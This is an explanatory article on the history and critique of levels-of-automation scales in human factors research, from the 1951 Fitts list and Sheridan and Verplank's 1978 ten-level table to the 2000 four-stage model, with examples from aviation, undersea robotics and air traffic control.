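# Levels-of-automation scales in human factors research and the AI autonomy levels that followed them

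## What a level of automation is and why researchers ranked it

A level of automation is a rank on a scale of how much of a task a computer does and how much say the person keeps. At the lowest level the person does everything by hand, at the highest the computer does everything, and at the levels between them both have a part. The scales come from human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. The best-known one is a table of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Military laboratories, the engineering society that writes the carmakers' standards and, since 2023, AI laboratories have published similar scales.

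### Dividing work between people and machines

The scales grew out of function allocation, the older design problem of deciding which functions go to the human and which to the machine. In 1950 ten American psychologists worked on this problem for air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked what men should do and what machines should do, and drew up a comparison that engineers still call the Fitts list.

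| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
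| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgment | |

The psychologists qualified their list, writing that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later and that some of their own statements were little better than informed opinion.

Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever side, person or machine, does it better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this comparison allocation and describes two other strategies. Leftover allocation automates every function that engineers know how to automate and gives people the rest. Economic allocation uses a person wherever that costs less than automation. All three strategies assign each function permanently, and Inagaki uses an airliner to show why that fails. During take-off, pilots usually handle both lateral navigation (the path over the ground) and vertical navigation (the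 height). In the climb they may hand the vertical part to the automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. If the assignment had to stay fixed for the whole flight, a designer could automate one function, both, or neither, and none of these designs would be practical.

Some functions cannot be assigned to the person or the machine alone. A lane-keeping system, for example, applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver continues to steer. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) says more generally that people usually perform their assigned functions best with machine help in sensing, processing and displaying information.

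Fitts and colleagues also considered partial automation. A few pages before the list, they described four possible kinds of traffic control, ordered from least to most human involvement: fully automatic control; automatic control with a human monitor; semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions; and control by people with better displays and computers to help them. They distrusted the human monitor most, because people doing long, inactive tasks become bored and inattentive. They preferred to have machines check people, for instance with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They had some laboratory evidence on inattention, but they listed the claim about monitoring automatic equipment among the hypotheses that still needed testing at work.

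### Supervisory control

Computers made supervisory control practical. In this arrangement, a person instructs and monitors a computer that controls the process itself for limited periods. Undersea work was an obvious use for it in the 1970s because many jobs on the sea floor differ each time, which rules out fixed automation, and engineers did not know how to build a robot that could do them alone.

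*Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, by Brooks and Sheridan, describes one such system, a computer-controlled remote arm called SUPERMAN. The operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine performs the well-defined ones. To program it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator moves the arm onto the nut and presses a button to record the position, adds a command to grip, turns the gripper half a turn and records that too, then enters a short outward pull and a conditional command. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and repeats the cycle. If it meets less, the nut is free and the program ends. The program works for a nut in any orientation because the computer adjusts the recorded positions to match where the arm starts.

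While the program runs, the operator can take over at once by pulling on the control handle, or can press a stop button. The handle and the arm may by then be in different positions, so even with one arm and one operator, the system needs a special transition state to remove the mismatch before manual control resumes.

### What happens to the person

The difficulties on the human side are harder to see than a misaligned handle, and researchers have developed several measures for them.

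**Situation awareness** is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of it and ability to predict what comes next. An air traffic controller who has it knows where the aircraft are, sees that two are on converging courses and can tell roughly when they will meet. The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988. Her firm, SA Technologies, cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible failure of situation awareness, because the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Johnson, in *Human Error and Group Work*, warns against letting the term become a catch-all, as "high workload" had been.

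**Workload** is the mental demand a task places on the operator, and researchers usually measure it by asking operators to rate it. A pilot making an instrument approach in 1951 had to cross-check course and heading and work out which heading to fly. A radar operator on the ground reduced that demand by calling out headings and rates of descent.

The **out-of-the-loop problem** is the difficulty people have noticing a failure and taking over after automation has been doing the work. An automatic controller in a chemical plant may compensate for a developing fault, so the operator sees steady readings until the fault is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count both monitoring and supervisory control as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. On that view, the SUPERMAN operator is out of the loop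 while the nut program runs.

**Return-to-manual performance** is how well people do a task by hand after the automation doing it fails. An experimenter might switch off a simulated autopilot without warning and record how far the aircraft strays before the pilot brings it back on course.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic explanation of why people do badly at that moment. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who mainly studied the process industries, where operators run continuous plant from a control room. She started from leftover allocation, in which a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them but still leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. In an automated plant, these tasks amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

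Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A former expert who has since only monitored the process may now control it like an inexperienced operator. They also have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

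People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond suddenly to a failure doesn't have that time.

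Monitoring an automated system is also difficult, because laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. And if a computer is used because it can make decisions faster and consider more variables than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

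Automation removes the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

She bases her argument on other people's studies and on plant practice, not on an experiment of her own, and the studies' results are mixed. In one, performance was worse with computer aid because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Her argument therefore explains how automation can make operators worse at taking over, but not when that harm outweighs the benefits.

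Bainbridge's remedies included a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, which is not the case for an aircraft in flight. Another remedy was partial automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) contrasted the traditional choice between human and machine with intermediate levels, which researchers had begun to discuss as a way of keeping operators involved. To test that idea, experimenters had to name the levels and rank them.

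### What a scale ranks

Scales with numbered levels can rank different things. Level-of-automation scales rank how work is divided between a person and a computer. Autonomy scales rank how independently a system acts in use, and capability scales rank how well it performs, regardless of how much independence people give it.

Two devices that Inagaki describes show that a more capable machine can have less autonomy than a simpler one. The collision-avoidance system on airliners detects that two aircraft are on course to collide and works out an escape manoeuvre, but it cannot move the controls. It announces "climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure that it is wrong. The logic that holds back the engine-fire bell during take-off is far simpler, but it acts without anyone's approval. It withholds the warning until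 the aircraft has reached a certain height, for example 400 feet, or until a set time has passed.

Autonomy and the division of work are more closely related, because a more independent machine usually leaves the person less to do, but they are still distinct. For example, SUPERMAN removes the nut without help, but a person wrote the program, started it and can stop it at any point.

All these scales are ordinal, which means they rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Level 3 is above level 2 and level 4 is above level 3, but the two steps aren't necessarily equal, and level 8 doesn't mean twice as much automation as level 4. A comparison on an ordinal scale is valid only if it stays true under any renumbering that keeps the levels in the same order.

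Which of two groups of systems has the higher mean level can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one group has systems at levels 2, 2 and 8, and another has three systems at level 3. The first group has the higher mean, 4 against 3. If the scale is renumbered so that the upper levels are closer together and the old 8 becomes a 4, the levels stay in the same order, but the first group's mean drops to about 2.7, below the second's. The medians, 2 and 3, are the same under both numberings.

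Ranking levels also assumes that each step up adds more of the same thing. If one step gives the computer more work and the next only reduces the information it gives the person, some designs will have no clear place on the scale. A higher rank also does not mean a better design. Fitts and colleagues ordered their four kinds of control by human participation, and the one they trusted least, the human monitor, ranked second, next to full automation. Experiments are needed to find out whether people perform better or worse at some point along the scale.

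### Descent and resemblance

Anyone who ranks the steps between manual and automatic control will produce a scale of some sort, so two scales may look alike without either having influenced the other. The 1978 table resembles the four kinds of control from 1951, but that doesn't show that it came from them. Showing influence requires a documented link: a citation, a shared author or a shared committee. Inagaki's table of ten levels has such a link, because he credits the idea to Sheridan and Verplank and names the later simplification by Sheridan that he copied.

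Even a documented link shows only that the later authors knew the earlier scale, not that they knew what experiments had found about people working at its middle levels. They could have borrowed the format without the findings, so each case needs checking for both.

The main scales, with one measure built on them, are these:

- **1978:** Sheridan and Verplank publish ten levels for a person and a computer controlling an undersea robot.
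- **1999:** Endsley and Kaber publish a taxonomy of ten levels and test it in a simulated control task.
- **2000:** Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens apply levels separately to four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action.
- **2000s:** American military and government laboratories publish autonomy scales for unmanned vehicles.
- **2014:** A meta-analysis compares experiments by degree of automation, a measure that combines stage and level.
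- **2014:** SAE International issues J3016, with six levels of driving automation numbered 0 to 5.
- **2023:** Researchers at Google DeepMind publish the Levels of AGI framework, which ranks capability and autonomy separately.
- **2025 and 2026:** Several groups propose autonomy levels for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf.

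## The ten-level scale of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their 188-page report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. It covers work from March 1977 to June 1978 and reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. Later authors have sometimes misstated the setting. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots that share control with people, traces the scale to NASA missions, but the abstract of the 1978 report mentions only undersea work.

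Divers were then working close to the limits of depth and skill, while remotely operated arms were slower and clumsier than hands and their cameras showed little in murky water. A robot that needed no operator would have avoided both problems, but Sheridan and Verplank wrote that nobody yet knew how to build one (quoted in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, 2011). Sheridan and Verplank proposed supervisory control and levels of automation as ways to get some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy.

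Sheridan and Verplank wrote that computers might take over certain human functions, but that this would put greater demands on others. They therefore expected the need for good interaction between people and computers to "increase, not diminish" as computers improved.

### The original table

The three-page table was titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". It covers one such step, meaning a single choice like where to grip an object, and a dive contains a great many of these choices.

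For each level, one column described the arrangement in words, a second listed what the human did, and a third listed what the computer did. Arrows between the second and third columns showed which act led to which. The entries came from a list of six functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it.

Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 to show how this worked, adding the reporting functions from level 8 so that one diagram contains every element. The human requests options and the computer gets them, then the human asks for a selection and the computer makes one. Once the human approves it, the computer starts the action. Finally, if the human asks what happened, the computer reports. They consider the change harmless because a footnote to the original table mentioned other possible variations.

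*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the ten descriptions from the first column. The table below paraphrases them beside the shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the version most people cite.

| Level | Table of 1978 | List of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the human makes all decisions and takes all actions |
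| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not perform | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
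| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did | The computer acts, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | The computer informs the human only if asked |
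| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the human | The computer informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does it, whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human |

### One decision at six levels

As an illustration, suppose that an unmanned vehicle has found a lost instrument package on the sea floor. The arm could grip it by a lifting ring, by the frame or around the casing, and the decision is which of these to use. Under the 1978 wording, six of the levels would work like this:

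- Level 1: The operator studies the video, thinks of the possible grips, chooses the ring and gives the command. The computer then moves the arm.
- Level 4: The computer selects the ring and marks it on the screen. The operator can grip the ring, grip the frame instead, or leave the package where it is.
- Level 5: The computer selects the ring and waits. The arm moves only when the operator approves.
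- Level 6: The computer announces that it will grip the ring in 30 seconds, and does so unless the operator stops it.
- Level 7: The computer grips the ring and then reports that it has done so.
- Level 10: The computer decides whether to recover the package at all. If it does, it also decides whether to inform the operator.

The computer does the same analysis and makes the same choice at levels 5 and 6, but the levels differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the ring has corroded and the operator is looking at another screen. At level 5 the arm stays still and the dive loses some time, while at level 6 the arm pulls on the ring and may break it.

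The operator's approval at level 5 is also a weaker safeguard than it seems if she can't judge the computer's choice. Bainbridge made this point about computers that weigh more variables than a person can, and do it faster. The scale's levels describe the operator's right to refuse, whether or not she has the time or knowledge to use it.

Inagaki applies the levels to existing equipment. He puts a diagnostic program that displays several possible faults, each with a degree of belief, at level 2 or 3, and one that displays only the most likely fault at level 4. He also puts the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4, since it only advises the pilots.

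Another of Inagaki's cases falls between levels 6 and 7. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had reacted immediately to a ground-proximity warning, but the speed brake they had extended earlier for the descent was still out. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have avoided the crash. Level 6 would not have worked because there was no time to wait for a veto, and at level 7 the pilots would hear about the retraction only afterwards. A designer might prefer a system that announces the retraction and immediately performs it. None of the ten levels describes that arrangement, although the 1978 footnote allowed for variants.

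### What the shorter list left out

Sheridan himself began shortening the level descriptions before 2000. The list Inagaki prints, from Sheridan's 1992 work, already has one line per level, from no computer assistance at the first level to the computer ignoring the human at the last.

The shorter list omits the 1978 table's column of human functions and its arrows. The computer is the subject of nearly every line. It offers, suggests, executes and informs. The 1978 table showed that the human had to request options before the computer produced any, and that the computer might report only when asked. The shorter list keeps the computer's part of these exchanges but omits most of their order.

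The 2000 list also has a different title, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* gives as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", with no mention of a single step. Johnson and colleagues think researchers later applied the levels far beyond their original scope, to all the activity of complex systems. They illustrate the problem with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest in which driverless vehicles had to navigate a set course. A vehicle that completed the course was fully autonomous at that task but might still be unable to fetch groceries. Almost any machine can reach the top of the scale if its task is defined narrowly enough. An entrant that could follow a road but not cope with traffic would be "fully autonomous" if the task were redefined as following an empty road.

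The wording changed most at level 1. In the 1978 version the human makes the decision and the computer carries it out, so the original scale did not start at manual control. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels in the same way. SUPERMAN, the remote arm that takes a nut off a bolt, fits the old level 1 well, because the operator works out every position and command and the computer then executes them. It has no obvious place on the newer list, because the computer gives some assistance, which excludes level 1, but offers no alternatives, which excludes level 2.

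Johnson and colleagues, who worked from the original table, describe its level 1 differently, as the human handling the entire task without automation. They list the human's functions at that level as getting the options, selecting an action and starting it. That list fits either reading, since none of the three functions covers what happens after the start. The written description is better evidence because it mentions turning the job over to the computer.

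At level 10 of the 1978 scale, as Tsamados and colleagues reproduce it, the computer decides whether the job needs doing and may still inform the human. Later wording has the computer ignore the human, which removes that possibility and makes the top level sound more extreme than it was. Level 6 changed similarly, from giving the human "plenty of time" to stop an action to allowing a "restricted time" for a veto. A two-second warning would fit the later wording but hardly the original.

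Even the less obvious changes can mislead readers. On the 1978 scale the computer recommends a single option from level 3 upwards, but on the 2000 list it does so only from level 4. Two experimenters using different versions could therefore assign different levels to a decision aid that displays all the options and recommends one.

### Who proposes, who approves and who hears about it

Both versions rank how authority over one decision is divided between human and computer, but the criterion that separates the levels changes along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer goes in proposing an action. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. At levels 7 to 9 the computer always does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what the human is told afterwards. At level 10, in its original form, the computer also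 decides whether to act at all.

Moving a system from level 7 to level 8 therefore automates nothing further. The operator now has to ask for information that used to arrive unprompted. One defense of this order is that a person who doesn't know what happened has less say over what happens next. But in that case the scale measures authority, and a higher number doesn't necessarily mean that the computer does more work.

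Johnson and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing task work from teamwork. The scale puts parts of the job itself (getting options, selecting and starting) on the same line as parts of the coordination between two parties (requesting, approving and telling). They also doubt that the line is properly ordered. If the computer can filter the options and the human has no other way to find out what they are, the computer may hold most of the power, even though getting options seems a lesser function than choosing among them. In the undersea example, an operator who can't see through the murky water and receives a list of two grips can choose freely between them and never learn that there was a third.

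They criticize level 6 by distinguishing two senses of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. The machine in their redrawn diagram is fully self-sufficient because it can perform every part of the task, but it has no self-direction because it does nothing until the human asks. A rating of six out of ten describes neither of these well. The example depends partly on their redrawing, but only the human column of the table contains requests, so the human always starts the exchange there too. They also notice that the description of level 6 relies on the human being able to stop the action, yet the table contains no function for stopping.

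The scale doesn't cover some forms of cooperation. Inagaki takes from Sheridan a distinction between trading control, in which the human and the computer take turns at a function, and sharing it, in which they work on it simultaneously. Power steering is shared control because the computer adds to the driver's effort. Nobody proposes or approves anything there, so the ten levels barely apply. They fit discrete decisions, such as whether an arm should grip an object, better than continuous steering.

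The 1978 report did not base the order of the levels on measurements of how well people worked at each one. Its abstract describes a review of existing knowledge and models that ends with research needs. Tsamados and colleagues list Endsley and Kaber among the critics who later complained that the taxonomy lacked empirical validation. In its first years, the scale offered a vocabulary, but there were no experimental findings about its middle levels.

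### What Sheridan said later

In 2000 Sheridan remarked, in a passage quoted by Johnson and colleagues, that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the prevailing notion in the 1970s that a system was either automated or not. Critics had complained that the levels gave no guidance on how to use them in design, and Sheridan replied that the original paper was never meant to give any. He added that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms.

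Sheridan's defence answers the complaint against the 1978 table, which does distinguish several arrangements between manual and automatic, as he claims. The defence is weaker for later work, because the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-authored, proposed using levels, together with measures of human performance, to evaluate automation designs. Johnson and colleagues object that the levels add little to such a method beyond labels, because a designer still has to build one version, test it, build another and compare the two.

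Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale later shrank to eight levels and that its relevance has declined even among its original authors. They add that it still influences how organisations judge a machine's sophistication. The scale is badly suited to that use because it describes a single decision.

### One axis or two

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, criticizes the scale for putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line. He argues that this forces designers to choose a point on the line, so that more automation always appears to mean less human control. He acknowledges that he helped spread the idea by repeating it in his own textbook.

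He proposes to separate the two quantities. On his diagram, automation increases from left to right and human control increases from bottom to top, which gives four regions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle riding, piano playing, baking | Complex, poorly understood tasks that call for creative decisions |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

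A single line can't represent the upper right region, where human control and automation are both high, and Shneiderman often considers this region the best choice. He mentions surgical robots, which do a great deal of the work and thereby give surgeons finer control, letting them make more precise incisions in organs that are difficult to reach.

He does not recommend that region for every task. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano generally want to play it themselves. Engineers can also leave more of the control of a task to the machine as they standardise its setting, as they have with elevator shafts.

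Automation and human control can both be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, the user manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. He approves of devices that limit human control to prevent deadly mistakes. For example, a jet engine's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

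One of his criticisms of Sheridan and Verplank, that computer autonomy was a central goal of their ten levels, is historically doubtful. They had said that full autonomy was out of reach for undersea work and that better computers would increase the need for interaction with people. Full automation is at the top of their table, but nothing in those remarks suggests it was their goal.

A defender could also reply that the trade-off is real for a single decision, which is what the table was built to describe. If a computer may grip the ring without the operator's approval, the operator has less authority over that grip than if approval were required, and adding a second axis does not change this. A surgical robot can combine high automation with high human control because an operation contains many decisions. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the machine controls the small movements that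 carry out the cut. On this account, the decisions that matter to the person are at low levels of automation and the rest are at high levels.

The original level 1 also supports a defense of the scale. At that level the human makes every decision and the computer carries them out, which is close to what Shneiderman wants in the upper right of his diagram. He took his version of the scale from the 2000 paper, where the computer gives no help at level 1. His objection therefore applies more strongly to that shortened list than to the 1978 table, although the human's authority falls as the levels rise in both.

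Two axes are still a simplification. Before Shneiderman wrote, Kaber had asked again whether levels are useful at all, and *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* summarises two replies. Endsley reviewed their benefits, while Christopher Miller was more critical and considered them only an attempt to reduce the many dimensions of human-robot interaction. If he is right, two axes lose less information than one, but it is still necessary to specify which decision is being rated. Shneiderman classes anti-lock brakes as low in human control, which is right for the rapid release and reapplication of the brakes. But the driver still decides when to brake and where to steer, so someone rating the whole manoeuvre could reasonably put the same car in the upper right.

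Shneiderman's objection is strongest when somebody gives one number to an entire system, as many users of the scale have done. A single level for a surgical robot would have to average the surgeon's choice of incision with the machine's control of its own motors, and would describe neither. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had partly addressed this problem in 2000 by giving each of four stages of a task its own level. Shneiderman accepted that the stages refined the discussion, but he thought they still implied that full automation is the goal.

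## The four-stage model of 2000

The four-stage model divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and rates the automation of each stage separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Sheridan had also co-written the 1978 table. Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens were psychologists who studied attention and the monitoring of automation.

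They found a single scale inadequate because the ten levels describe a system's output, meaning which options it offers, whether it acts and what it reports afterwards. Much automation works on the input instead. For example, an air traffic control display might project the paths of two aircraft ten minutes ahead. This saves the controller a lot of mental arithmetic, but the display offers no options, so, like the SUPERMAN arm, it has no clear place on the condensed ten-item list.

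### What each stage covers

The stages follow a simple account of information processing in which people sense information, perceive it and hold it in working memory, reach a decision, and respond. Parasuraman and colleagues matched each step with a class of functions that a machine could perform. They called these classes "types" of automation, but "stages" later became the common term.

| Stage | What the work consists of | Low automation | High automation |
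|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and registering data | A radar scans the sky in a fixed pattern | The system filters the data and shows only the items it has selected |
| Information analysis | Combining data, drawing inferences, predicting | A display extends an aircraft's present course into the future | The system combines many variables into one value or a summary suited to the situation |
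| Decision selection | Choosing among possible actions | The computer lists the options | The computer chooses and proceeds without approval |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | A person sorts and staples photocopies by hand | The copier sorts, collates and staples them |

Between the two extremes of automated information acquisition, a system might list the most urgent flights first or highlight one that has a problem. All the raw data stay on the screen, so the controller can still find an aircraft that the system failed to highlight. A filter instead removes whatever it ranks low, so the controller can't find a wrongly removed aircraft on the screen.

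One of the paper's examples of the analysis stage is a display aid for airports with converging runways. Controllers must space the aircraft on one approach relative to those on the other, which means imagining one line of traffic laid over the other. The aid makes this projection for them and displays it.

The paper numbers the levels only for decision selection, using the ten items of the condensed list. For the other stages, it describes a continuum from low to high and gives examples along it.

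### Profiles instead of a single number

Each stage has its own scale, so a system has a profile of four levels. Parasuraman and colleagues drew two example profiles. System A has moderate to high automation of information acquisition and low automation of the other three stages. System B has high automation at all four stages.

A sonar station could have the first profile. It sweeps the water and highlights faint echoes, and the crew identify them, decide how to respond and act. Automatic emergency braking in a car comes close to the second profile because it detects an obstacle, estimates the time to impact, decides to brake and applies the brakes.

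Profiles also show where two similar devices differ. A ground-proximity warning system and an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft both detect terrain and predict whether the aircraft will hit it. The warning system recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot can ignore, which puts it at level 4 for decision selection. The avoidance system takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

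Some profiles cannot be ranked as more or less automated without deciding how much each stage counts. For example, one system may have high automation of analysis and low automation of action, while another has the reverse. Researchers later made such a decision when they combined stages and levels into a single ranking.

### The design procedure

The paper presents the design procedure as a flow chart. A designer following it would:

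1. Decide which of the four stages to automate.
2. Pick a candidate level, or a range of levels, for each of them.
3. Test the candidates against the primary criteria, which concern the people using the system: workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.
4. Test the surviving candidates against the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the cost of wrong actions.
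5. Adjust the stages and levels, and test again.

Automation can improve or worsen workload. The *Automation* chapter of the 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns of equipment that adds work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and removes it during cruise, when they have little to do. Situation awareness suffers because people notice fewer of the changes they don't make themselves. Complacency means failing to check a system because it has nearly always been right, and it is most likely when operators have other tasks. The concern about loss of skill comes from Bainbridge.

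Suppose a team is designing an aid that resolves conflicts between flight paths. In simulator trials, controllers' workload falls as the automation of decision selection rises to level 5 and hardly changes after that, while their situation awareness worsens from level 6 upwards. On the primary criteria, the team would choose level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the controller approves.

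The team then finds that the aid is wrong in one conflict out of fifty. A controller who approves a wrong suggestion in a hurry could bring two aircraft too close together. The team can go back to level 4 or make the aid more reliable. Either way, they have to repeat the trials, because controllers may behave differently with the changed system.

Parasuraman and colleagues assessed wrong actions by their risk, defined in the usual way as the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it causes. If a computer puts arriving flights in a poor order once in 100 decisions, and each mistake causes three minutes of delay, the average delay is about two seconds per decision. Asking a controller to approve every decision could easily take more of her time than the mistakes do. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore considered low-risk decisions good candidates for high automation.

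They also accepted high automation of some dangerous decisions where a person could not respond in time. For example, if certain serious faults occur in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core automatically.

### The air traffic control example

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the model to future air traffic control and recommended these levels:

- **Information acquisition and analysis:** high, provided that the system proves reliable.
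- **Decision selection:** high in low-risk situations only. In all others the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4.
- **Action implementation:** moderate, if designers do adopt high decision automation for risky situations.

In their low-risk case, an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude in otherwise empty airspace, and the computer may choose and send the correction. In their high-risk case, an aircraft is climbing towards several others stacked above it. A suggested way to avoid them would help the controller, but she should keep the authority to choose and to act. The recommendation on action implementation is a fallback for when the computer does make the risky choice, because a person who has to carry out part of the action gets a last chance to reconsider it.

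The same limit on risky decisions appears in a 1998 US National Research Council report that Parasuraman and Wickens helped to edit. The example applies a position that two of the three authors already held, so it does not show that a designer with no prior position would arrive at these levels.

The boundary between low and high risk is also a difficulty, because someone or something has to decide which kind of situation this is before the right level can apply. If the computer decides, it has already made a judgment about risk, and a wrong one could give it authority in a high-risk situation, where that authority was meant to be withheld. If the controller decides, she has one more decision to make when she is busy.

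### How far the model guides a choice

In their abstract, Parasuraman and colleagues offer "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", and to what extent. In the body of the paper, they say that the model does not prescribe what designers should automate. These statements are compatible if "objective" means only that designers can measure the criteria. They compare their approach with choosing what to automate by technical feasibility or cost alone, and their claim to objectivity is reasonable in that comparison.

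But the procedure includes no rule for weighing one criterion against another. If level 5 reduces workload and level 3 preserves more skill, two competent teams could follow every step and choose different levels. Designers also need data on how people perform at each candidate level, which the model cannot supply.

A later exchange about levels dealt partly with whether anyone can supply it in general form. David Kaber, who had worked on levels with Endsley, wanted more detailed accounts of how people respond to different levels, a position he summarised in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019). Wickens replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

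Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were less hopeful. They cite several airlines that wrote a fixed hierarchy of levels into their policies and then dropped it, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. Researchers could use a separate hierarchy for each stage or function, but they argue that the more closely such a description fits one cockpit, the less it can predict about another. This objection applies to the four-stage model, though four scales are few enough to allow comparisons between systems.

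### Where the stages overlap

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their account of human information processing was a gross simplification, meant to give designers a structure they could use. In practice, the stages overlap in time, and people often act in order to perceive, as when a driver edges forward to see round a parked van.

The overlap still causes trouble in design. A filter belongs to information acquisition, but removing an aircraft from the screen is in effect a judgment that the aircraft doesn't matter, which is analysis. It also removes any action involving that aircraft from the controller's options. A designer who rates the system high on acquisition and low on decision selection could miss how much the filter affects the later stages.

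One guideline in the FAA chapter fits badly with dividing a task by stage. Citing a 1996 study by Vortac and colleagues, it advises designers to automate a "behavioral module" completely or leave it manual. A module is a set of actions that people have practised together so often that they perform it with little effort, and the chapter warns that automating part of one brings no advantage and may worsen performance. For example, if a controller reads a flight's data and updates its record in one practised routine, automating only the reading might disrupt the routine.

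In later slides published by NASA, Wickens presents automation as assisting people at two stages of information processing instead of four. With two stages, there are fewer boundaries to argue over, but a designer learns less about which part of the work a machine has taken over.

### The charge of "abracadabra" and the 2008 reply

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attacked the practice of allocating functions by asking who does what. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the form of the Fitts list. They argued that automating part of the work transforms what people do in the rest of it and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how to make people and machines get along.

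Dekker repeated the criticism with Erik Hollnagel in 2004 and extended it to situation awareness, workload and trust in automation. They called these "folk models", everyday ideas without scientific standing.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, accusing the critics of caricaturing their framework and making factual and conceptual errors about it. They defended the three concepts by citing a large body of experiments and measures based on behaviour, physiology and self-rating. The third step of the design procedure depends on such measures, because two of its four primary criteria are workload and situation awareness.

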